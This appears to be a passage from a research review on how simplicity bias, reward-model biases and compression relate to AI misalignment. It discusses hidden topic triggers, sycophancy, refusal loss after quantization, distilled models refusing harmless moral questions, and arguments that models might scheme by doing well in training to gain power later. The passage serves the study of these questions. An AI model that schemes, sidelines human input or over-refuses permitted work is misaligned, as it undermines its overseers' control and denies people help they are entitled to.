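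The good examples had made it useful for the model to learn a condition, but it learned "behave badly when the prompt looks like code" instead of "write insecure code". This may also explain why mixing in good examples worked much less well for Soligo and colleagues. Code looks very different from conversation, so the condition is easy to represent, whereas medical and financial advice look much alike.

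The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model answered the standard questions normally, so designers who test only those questions would miss the misalignment. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when someone complained of being bored on a fishing trip, and never when the person was bored on a road trip.

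### Reward models that favour length and agreement

Developers also train language models on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. A common version assumes that

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The language model then trains to produce high-scoring answers. The intended objective is a good answer, but length and agreement with the user can serve as proxies for quality because longer answers often contain more information and users are often right.

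Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of about the same length, then with a correct one more than twice as long. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance in the first comparison but usually chose the correct answer when it was longer, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models instead preferred the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

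The bias towards agreement was more consistent. The researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a suggested answer from the user. The table shows how often the model gave its highest score to the user's suggestion.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
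| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Without a suggestion, every model would have chosen the right answer. DeBERTa's low score in the last column shows that a suggestion can also confuse a model, so not every error comes from a preference for agreement. The scores of AllenAI's model fit such a preference best. Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing a single direction from the models' activations. The same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

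### Learned proxies and flawed ratings

A reward model can favour agreement with the user because the raters did, even when the user was wrong. It can also favour agreement when the raters judged well, if agreement accompanies correct answers so often that the model uses it as a shortcut. Training introduces the proxy only in the second case. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work that makes a similar distinction between an average bias towards a feature in the preferences and a correlation between that feature and real quality.

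In an experiment in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), reward models could use the phrase "Yes, you are right" as a shortcut because it was correlated with correct answers in the training data. When that correlation was weaker in the test data, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47%, about the same as random scoring.

The best evidence from real ratings compares a reward model's choices with people's on the same answers. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more like a list or heavier in jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) but a clear positive one with a strong reward model's choices (0.36).

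For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. In the training data, raters had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the comparisons where only one answer contained it. Such a small imbalance may reflect real differences in quality, so the reward models seem to have learned a general rule from a weak correlation. But for flattery, the reward models preferred the rewritten answers about as often as people did, so that bias could come largely from human taste. The comparison used only 100 pairs of answers for each feature, and its human judges were not the raters who had produced the training data.

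Other evidence suggests that human ratings favor agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. Ratings from a language model can have a similar flaw. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model produced preferences under written principles discouraging flattery, but a reward model fitted to those preferences still gave flattery a positive weight.

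Training against the reward can then enlarge a small bias, whatever its source. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

(original probability) × e^(k r)

where k measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing always earns one more point than correcting the user. At k = 1 the model agrees about 40% of the time, and at k = 2 about 65%. If it had never agreed at the start, there would be nothing to amplify. In real reward models the gap varies from prompt to prompt, but Shapira and colleagues found that gaps favouring agreement were common.

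The source of the bias determines whether more data helps. If length or agreement is only a shortcut, designers can add comparisons in which the longer or more agreeable answer is worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with artificial examples and reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. If the raters favour agreement, a reward model that shares their bias predicts their choices better than one that scores true quality, so training on more ratings of the same kind would make the model reproduce the bias more accurately.

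Removing a feature's influence can also discard information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier attempts to separate reward from length, which lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

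## What does a model lose when it is pruned, quantized or distilled?

Compressed models often keep almost the same average score but get worse at rare and difficult cases. Compression can also change how often a language model refuses harmful requests or gives stereotyped answers, and the direction depends on the model and the method. The best evidence that compression favours simpler rules comes from methods that involve further training, such as distillation. Rounding a finished model's weights can greatly change its behaviour, but studies so far don't show a consistent drift towards simpler or less aligned behaviour.

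### Three ways to shrink a model

Developers compress models so that they need less memory, respond faster or run on a phone. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Wanda, a method for language models, also takes into account how large each weight's input usually is, and gives the weight a score of

|weight| × size of its input

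Magnitude pruning would remove a weight of 0.1 before a weight of 0.5. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input. If the weight of 0.5 has an input of size 1 and the weight of 0.1 has an input of size 10, their scores are 0.5 and 1, so Wanda would remove the weight of 0.5 first. Structured pruning removes whole parts of a network instead of scattered weights. Scattered zeros may save no storage or time, because ordinary software still stores and multiplies them. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) found that they saved neither on Apple hardware.

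Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In a common 4-bit scheme, the software divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to one of 16 values spaced evenly across its group's range. If a group's weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, those values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. Storing a scale and an offset for each group brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 4 gigabytes. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose the rounded values.

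Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. The imitator is the student and the original is the teacher. For each input x, the student's loss is

Σ p(y | x) log (p(y | x) / q(y | x)), summed over possible outputs y

where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The loss is zero when the two models agree on all the training inputs, even if they would disagree on others.

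Distillation always involves training, so simplicity bias can affect which rule the student learns. The same is true when developers prune a network gradually while it trains, or keep training it with rounded weights. By contrast, one-step pruning and plain rounding alter the trained weights without searching for another solution that fits the data.

### Why average accuracy hides the loss

A drop in accuracy on a small share of cases barely changes the average. If accuracy on 1% of cases falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points (0.01 × 30), and a gain of about 0.3 points on the other 99% would cancel it out.

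In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for such losses in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, removing weights gradually, and compared them with unpruned networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

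| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. The smaller counts may mean little, because about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance at the 5% significance level. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly affects a network, yet it produced about 2,000 changed images, so many of those changes may be ordinary variation between sets of networks. The effect of pruning is much clearer at 70% and 90%.

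The images with changed answers were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of these images required fine distinctions, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also found that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Pruned networks therefore lost accuracy on unusual cases, but some of the images with changed answers had no clear right answer.

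### Compressed BERT models and shortcuts

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tested whether compression makes language models rely more on shortcuts. They gradually pruned BERT, an older model with 109 million parameters, while fine-tuning it. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share many words, one often follows from the other, so word overlap is a useful shortcut. A separate test, HANS, contains pairs for which this shortcut is unreliable. For example, "the lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "the judge thanked the lawyer".

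| Model | Ordinary test | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 20% of weights removed | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| 40% removed | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% removed | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| 70% removed | 81.8% | 52.2% |
| DistilBERT (distilled) | 82.3% | 51.2% |
| MiniLM (distilled) | 83.1% | 51.4% |
| Small model pretrained from scratch | 81.6% | 52.2% |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8% | 51.6% |

Removing 20% of the weights slightly improved the ordinary score but lowered the HANS score by more than 4 points. The fall towards 50% doesn't by itself prove that the model used the shortcut more. In half of the HANS pairs the second sentence does follow from the first, so a model scores about 50% whether it labels every pair as following or guesses. But the pruned models kept most of their skill on the ordinary test. Within that test, the gap in scores between examples that a shortcut can solve and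 harder ones grew from 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed to 22.7 points with 85% removed. This makes greater reliance on shortcuts the more likely explanation.

The evidence that distillation itself does harm is weaker. The last four models in the table all have 66 million parameters, and the two that were not distilled did about as badly on HANS as the two that were. Du and colleagues argue that distillation adds to the problem. They divided each model's relative drop between the ordinary and shortcut-breaking tests by BERT's drop. Averaged over three tasks, the ratio was 1.16 for both distilled models, 1.13 for the small model pretrained from scratch and 1.155 for the shortened BERT. These differences are small, so having fewer parameters may explain most of the effect.

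They estimate how hard each training example is by measuring how much its loss varies across copies of the model pruned to different levels, and treat examples with little variation as easy. These estimates agreed with an existing division into easy and hard examples 82.8% of the time. They then smooth the distillation training according to the estimated difficulty, because compressed models tend to become overconfident on easy examples. In their experiments, this improved results on the shortcut-breaking tests without lowering ordinary accuracy.

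### What a student learns from its teacher

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave the teacher and student the same design, so the student's capacity couldn't explain any differences between them. Each image contained up to three clues to its class: a photograph, a picture of clothing and a box of random pixels whose position depended on the class. When both models trained on images with the box, the student, like its teacher, learned to use the box and ignore the other clues.

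A student could also learn a rule its teacher never used. If the teacher relied on the box, and the student's training images also contained matching clothing, the student could reproduce the teacher's answers by looking at the clothing. Training on labels has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues found that it often helped to match how the teacher's output responds to small changes in the input, or to match its internal representations, but neither method transferred the teacher's rules perfectly.

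Other image experiments also give mixed results. In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), simple distillation on data with artificial misleading cues produced students barely better than chance on test images, while a more advanced method kept accuracy high. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that students usually became more biased than their teachers, though some generalised better.

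Language models can lose safety training during distillation even when the data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took small "student" models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them to imitate larger models on about 15,000 ordinary tasks. On one benchmark, a Gemma student went from complying with 16% of harmful requests to 51%, but only to 19% when the chat format's special markers were removed from the training data. On another benchmark, a Qwen student rose from 18% to 31% with the markers and stayed at 18% without them. A Llama student complied much more often on that second benchmark with or without the markers.

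Ordinary tasks contain no requests that the model should refuse, so "always help" fits them just as well as "help unless it would cause harm". The difference between formats suggests that the Gemma and Qwen students linked the new behaviour partly to the chat markers, much as models fine-tuned on insecure code linked bad behaviour to code-like prompts. The effect may not require imitating a teacher, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks raised the Gemma figure to 53%.

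Distillation doesn't always make models more compliant. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from reasoning models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while ordinary instruction-tuned models refused 0.5%. The distilled models also leaked private information less often.

### Refusal and truthfulness after quantization

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example of a language model that refused to write a phishing template at 16 bits but wrote one at 4 bits. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how common such changes were across 51 combinations of six models and several number formats, using another language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate, in either direction, for each format.

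| Format | Nominal bits | Largest change in refusal, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

Among the formats whose names begin with Q, large changes appeared only below 4 bits. But AWQ and GPTQ, which use 4 bits, did far more damage than the 2-bit Q format. Kadadekar also reports a second measure of refusal, which fell even further for some models. By that measure, seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions refused harmful requests at least 10 points less often, while their text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The largest fall was 68 points, in a small Llama model compressed with GPTQ. Its quality score rose, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved it.

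Other studies found 4-bit versions that behaved almost like the original. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had people rate the safety of answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its quantized versions. They judged 7.4% of the original's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for a 4-bit version made with the QUIK method. A 2-bit version gave unsafe answers 13.5% of the time, but its share of garbled or repetitive answers also rose, from 0.7% to 6.3%, which suggests a loss of competence. QUIK was the safest of three 4-bit methods for Llama but the least safe for a Mistral model.

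Truthfulness shows a similar pattern. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge simple statements true or false. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 97% at 16 bits and 95% or 97% at 4 bits, depending on the quantization method. Two 2-bit versions scored 85% and 68%, but a 2-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model scored 97%. Tests of the models' activations showed that quantized models still represented whether a statement was true, even when a prompt telling them to lie made them answer falsely. So a false answer doesn't necessarily mean that quantization erased the knowledge.

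Further training during quantization can matter more for safety than the number of bits. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama 2 model that originally gave harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful requests. Quantizing it with a method that also trained it on ten harmless conversations raised the rate to 15.1% at 8 bits and 16.9% at 4 bits. With ten harmful examples instead, the rate was above 65% at both. The rate for 4-bit AWQ, which involves no such training, was 42.4%, but that test used riskier sampling settings, under which the original model already had a rate of 29.8%. Training the quantized model to prefer the original's safe answers, while changing only the weights that mattered most for safety, restored most of the lost safety.

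### Bias that changes without changing the average

A model's average bias score can stay the same after quantization even when many of its answers change. If 10 answers in 100 switch from biased to unbiased and 10 switch the other way, the score doesn't change. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of answers switched without a significant change in the average. Answers the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change, and 4-bit models changed 4 to 6 times as much as 8-bit ones.

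Where average bias did change significantly, it was about as likely to fall as to rise. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

A lower bias score can also be misleading, because the model may have become more evasive rather than fairer. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) compared 50 quantized versions of small and medium-sized models with the originals. Bias fell in 26 of them, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often when the text did contain the answer. In the most extreme case, the share of biased answers fell by 15.1 points and the share of unnecessary "unknown" answers rose by 16.0, while accuracy fell by only 0.4.

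### General damage or a particular rounding error?

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared two explanations for why quantization might change refusal in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Refusal might be so fragile that any disturbance of that size would weaken it, or the change might depend on exactly how the rounding moves each weight.

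Quantization to 4 bits made one model more likely to produce harmful content and another less likely. When given the beginning of a compliant answer, a 4-bit Qwen model continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A 4-bit Llama model complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, compared with 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

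Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error, so the quantized weights are W + E. Kaya also built models with weights W − E, which reverses every error, and models with random errors of the same size. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers, in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
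| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 8-bit rounding error | +0.7 | −1.3 |

If s(E) is the change in behaviour that an error E produces, it has two parts:

directional part = (s(E) − s(−E)) / 2

general part = (s(E) + s(−E)) / 2

The directional part changes sign when the error does, while the general part stays the same, as damage from any disturbance would. The directional part is +4.6 for Qwen and −7.0 for Llama, and the general part is +1.6 and −3.3, respectively. Most of each change therefore came from the particular rounding error. Averaging over random errors should mostly cancel the directional part, and those averages were close to zero.

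Six random errors per model give only a rough estimate, and the individual results for Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5. The reversed errors had no significant effect by themselves, though the effect of each differed clearly from that of the real error. Still, the results help explain why studies of different quantized versions disagree. They also show that quality checks can miss a drop in compliance. Half of Llama's rounding error was enough to reduce compliance by 5.8 points, though it hardly changed how well the model predicted ordinary text.

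### Lost competence or a different rule?

A compressed model can fail because it no longer handles a case well, or because it now follows a different rule. Rath and Maliakkal's experiments with pruned language models suggest an example of each. They asked the models questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct option was always "unknown". The other two options were a stereotyped answer and an alternative. A model choosing at random would pick the stereotype a third of the time.

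After the pruning method Wanda removed 70% of its weights, a Gemma model chose the stereotyped answer 33% of the time, up from 6.5%. It had also become much worse at predicting text, so it had probably lost the ability to do the task. A Mistral model with half its weights removed chose the stereotyped answer 52% of the time, up from 28%, while its text prediction hardly got worse. Guessing would produce that answer only about a third of the time, so it can't explain the Mistral result. Gemma and a third model, Phi, showed almost no change in stereotyping with half their weights removed.

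Mistral might still have lost one ability, noticing when information is missing, and fallen back on associations from its training data. Researchers could test this by adding questions whose text states an answer that contradicts the stereotype. If the pruned model answered those correctly, it would still understand the text and be using the stereotype only to fill gaps.

A more general comparison would use rare distinguishing cases and other rare cases on which the original model is equally accurate. Suppose the original scores 80% on both sets in a yes-or-no test. If compression has damaged competence, the compressed model might score 55% on both. If the compressed model has switched to the proxy, it might still score 80% on the other cases but only 20% on the distinguishing ones, far worse than guessing. Adding random weight errors as large as those from compression would show how much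 any disturbance matters, and training a small model without distillation would show the effect of model size.

### Does compression for deployment make misalignment worse?

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that the trade-off between loss and complexity, which Elliott and colleagues later applied to agents, can lead training to a simple, misaligned solution. They also suggest that pruning or quantizing models for phones and robots will make the problem worse, because it sacrifices performance to lower complexity. They make this suggestion in a single sentence of a position paper and do not test it experimentally.

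The theory compares different solutions, whereas plain rounding only moves a model a short distance from the one it already has. A complex solution tolerates less rounding, as the Pythia tests showed, so an intended rule may break sooner than a simple proxy would. The model could then fall back on a shortcut it had also learned, or make scattered mistakes.

The suggestion is more plausible when training continues during compression. The pruned BERT models are consistent with it, as are the student models that learned the simplest clue in their images. The quantization results don't support a general drift, since bias and refusal increased in some cases and decreased in others. Pruning can improve safety when developers choose which weights to remove for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), targeted pruning reduced the rate of unsafe answers to about 4% in two Mistral models.

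Simpler behaviour is not always more harmful, either. "Refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak" is a simpler rule than "refuse harmful requests", so the Llama model that refused more harmful and harmless requests may have moved towards a simpler rule while giving fewer harmful answers. A test of the suggestion therefore has to measure both how often a model refuses and how well it separates harmful from harmless requests.

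These studies measured models' answers and classifications, not agents' goals. The mouse that learned to find cheese would allow a more direct test, because its cheese-finding policy had a higher local learning coefficient (LLC) than its earlier policy of going to the corner. Researchers could prune or round the mouse's weights and place the cheese away from the corner. The mouse would run efficiently to the corner if compression restored the simpler goal, but would wander or get stuck if compression only damaged its skills.

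## Does a preference for simplicity make misaligned goals more likely in advanced AI?

A preference for simplicity could make misaligned goals more likely, but nobody knows how large the effect is, and in some cases simplicity favours the intended goal. Experiments show that training can settle on a simpler rule when that rule does nearly as well as the intended one. Most arguments for a strong effect also assume that a harmful goal would be much simpler than a good one in a model that already understands human concepts, which the experiments don't show. A separate mathematical result shows that observing people's behaviour and favouring the simplest explanation isn't enough to determine what they want.

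### The complexity of human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2007 that human values are complex. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues combine this idea with the mathematics of simplicity bias. In outline, their argument is:

1. Acting on human values requires many contingent rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, so the values take many bits to specify.
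2. A much simpler rule can produce the same behaviour in most training cases.
3. Training can favour a simpler rule over one that fits the data slightly better.
4. Training may therefore produce a system that follows the simpler rule.

A preference for simplicity could produce misaligned goals even if designers write down the right objective. Suppose a developer supplies a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together single out one way of behaving, and that behaviour has the lowest possible loss. Training could still end at a simplified reading of the documents, because the free-energy trade-off described earlier favours the less complex solution until there is enough data. With unlimited data, training would produce the behaviour the documents specify.

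The simplified reading could also come from a real pattern in the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the example of a very capable system that learns people make worse decisions than it does. It might come to sideline human input without openly contradicting anyone.

Small networks are good evidence that training can favour a simpler rule, and the maze games show that simple rules can match the intended behaviour in most training cases. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input. Training first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that relied on memorisation. This supports the idea that training passes through simple solutions, but in this case training moved away from the simple solution, which was the better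 one.

The claim that human values take many bits has much less support. It rests on the observation that moral rules have many exceptions, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't measure how many bits a network would need. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the broader claim that current training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence.

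### Representing a concept and pointing to it

A model that has learned from human writing already represents concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. It needs them to predict text, whatever goal it has. The relevant cost is therefore the number of extra bits needed to turn an existing concept into a goal. In symbols, the comparison should use

K(goal | world model) instead of K(goal)

where K is description length and the bar means "given". The second quantity may be large even if the first is tiny.

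Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares two concepts, pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi probably takes more parameters to represent. But once a model has learned both concepts, it isn't clear that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure, because an instruction such as "go for that" is the same length whichever concept it refers to.

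Representing a concept may take only a small share of a model's parameters. Carlsmith supposes that a trillion-parameter model knows 10,000 or more concepts about as complicated as honesty, and devotes no more than 1% of its parameters to them. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or one millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative.

This is a strong reply to the claim that human values are too long to learn, but it doesn't show that training will pick out the right concept. A model that represents "what is good for the user" also represents "what the user will approve of" and "what a rater will score highly". If the model can specify each of these with a short description, a preference for simplicity barely favors one over another, and which one it learns depends on the training data. The experiments on reward models showed that human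 ratings sometimes fit the wrong concept better. Emergent misalignment also suggests that existing concepts can make a bad goal easier to learn.

A goal may be safe without exactly matching human values. But *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* acknowledges that the less an AI's motivations resemble ours, the harder it is for us to predict how they will apply in unfamiliar situations.

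### Search as a compressed policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, applies simplicity to the way a model chooses its actions. A model might contain a search procedure that considers possible actions or plans and picks the one that scores best on some internal objective. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. The argument that training might produce one is as follows:

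1. Some tasks involve so many different situations that a list of the right responses would be extremely long.
2. A search procedure with an objective can work out all those responses from a short description.
3. Training favours policies with short descriptions.
4. Training may therefore produce a model that searches, even if its designers never planned for one.

The mouse in the open grid shows how much a policy can be compressed. The mouse and the cheese can be placed in 14,520 ways, so a table listing one of four moves for each arrangement would take 29,040 bits, at 2 bits per entry. A rule such as "move to reduce your distance from the cheese" is far shorter and requires no search. If any of 80 cells may contain a wall, there are 2^80 layouts, or about 10^24. A table covering them all would be too large to store, and the simple rule gets the mouse stuck behind walls, but a short program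 that searches for the shortest route works in every layout.

If training always puts the cheese in the top left corner, the search program's target could be either "the cheese" or "the top left corner". The internal objective may therefore differ from the one the designers trained the model on, which Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem. If it does, a capable search program would competently pursue the wrong target in new mazes.

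The argument that a preference for simplicity makes misaligned goals more likely depends on the task and on what counts as simple in training. A short program can take many steps to run, and a neural network has a fixed number of layers in which to run it. A large collection of specialised rules may be easier to learn through gradient descent than such a program. Language models that write out their reasoning are less restricted, because they can continue a search over thousands of words.

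Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that a general search procedure with a replaceable goal is inefficient because it has to keep information that might be useful for some other goal and can't use shortcuts that work only for the current one. They point out that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts.

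Belrose and Pope also argue that an internal objective may not describe what the whole system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is enormous, the system will pick a plan that fools the classifier, such as one telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. They don't expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such a plan an extremely good score.

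This shows that a system can have an internal objective without pursuing it coherently in the world. In the example, the patient still doesn't get an operation, and the classifier judges only the wording of plans. But a system that predicted the consequences of its actions and scored those could behave quite differently.

Experiments support the general preference for short descriptions. The mouse experiments measured the agents' behaviour and the complexity of their policies, but did not test whether the agents search. A set of simple rules could also explain the results. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes its work as "still only speculative". It also says that if designers could prevent mesa-optimizers, they might not need to solve the inner alignment problem, because a system that doesn't optimize might not push a flawed objective to a harmful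 extreme.

### The simplicity argument for scheming

A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is a model that does well in training to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. It may do so to keep training from changing its goal. A schemer must understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the current training episode. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained with the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long, real-world tasks. This estimate is a personal judgement and isn't based mainly on arguments about simplicity.

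The argument from simplicity runs like this:

1. A model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to do well in training, if doing well helps it gain power later.
2. Training can therefore choose among a huge range of goals for a schemer, but only a few specific goals would make a model do well without scheming.
3. The simplest goal in the huge range is probably simpler than any of those few.
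4. Training favours simpler goals, so it favours schemers.

Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a numbered database, with simpler ones first. The designers' intended goal might be at location 12,634, a number that takes about 14 bits to write. If any of the first 100 concepts could serve as a schemer's goal, pointing to it takes at most 7 bits, a saving of about 7 bits. Carlsmith doubts that models work much like this, and the example needs an explanation of why concepts that are simple to represent would also be simple to point to.

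#### Which kind of simplicity?

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". One is the length of the program that results from rewriting the network's algorithm in ordinary code. This length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can matter when the goals are short. Another meaning is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this measure because training has to allocate parameters, and a simpler goal leaves more of them for other uses that earn reward.

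People also sometimes call a hypothesis simple because it is likely. In a town of a thousand people, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and it takes less evidence to establish. In the same sense, "the model is a schemer" may look simple because many different goals would make it true, even if no particular schemer has a short description. It is circular to call scheming simple in this sense and then argue that it is likely because training favors short descriptions.

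#### How large is the advantage?

Schemers and honest models both need to understand honesty, reward and human values, so a schemer can't be simpler by leaving those concepts out. Any difference in simplicity must come from the parameters needed to specify which concept is the goal. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, that could become goals. Giving each a different label takes 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, an average goal would need at most 50 more parameters than the simplest one, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

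If simplicity matters because it frees parameters, a goal that takes 50 fewer bits to specify has a negligible advantage. But if each additional bit halves a solution's probability, as it roughly does for functions in some small random networks, the simpler goal would be about 10^15 times as likely as the more complex one. The size of the effect therefore depends on how training selects for simplicity, and the experiments on small networks don't show which case applies to goals in a large model.

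Scheming also requires extra reasoning, because a schemer has to work out that good scores serve its long-term goal and look for chances to act on that goal safely. Hubinger treats a model as a world model, a search procedure and a goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between a schemer and an honest model. Carlsmith replies that the extra reasoning could require more parameters and take time that an honest model would spend on the task. He guesses that these disadvantages are substantially larger than any benefit from a simpler goal.

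The two-part code gives one reason to take that guess seriously. Suppose a schemer's goal takes 50 fewer bits to describe than a non-schemer's, but its extra reasoning makes it slightly worse at the task, which adds 0.001 bits per training example. After 50,000 examples the two total code lengths are equal, and after a million the schemer's is 950 bits longer. These figures are invented and the code idealises training, but the example shows that a small, persistent loss of performance can outweigh a fixed advantage in simplicity. If scheming doesn't reduce performance, more data of the same kind won't remove the advantage.

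#### A goal with no connection to training

If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the path it took didn't matter, a schemer's goal could be unrelated to what it was trained on. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins that ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, because that is the simplest long-term goal available. Carlsmith finds this implausible, partly because the path of training probably does matter.

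A defender could answer that concepts used often in training are easier to turn into goals, which would make a goal involving gold more likely than one involving hydrogen. But the intended goal and the reward are also prominent in training, so they would become easier to learn too.

Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken a model's motive to scheme, that is, to perform well in training in order to protect its current goal. Scheming would achieve little if training kept replacing that goal with a simpler one. The model would have a reason to scheme only if its goal were already about as simple as possible, or if it expected the selection for simplicity to be weak.

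### Counting goals

The simplicity argument resembles a more basic argument that counts goals. According to this argument, many more goals would make a model scheme than would make it do well honestly, so without other information we should expect a schemer. Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument by constructing a similar one that gives the wrong answer.

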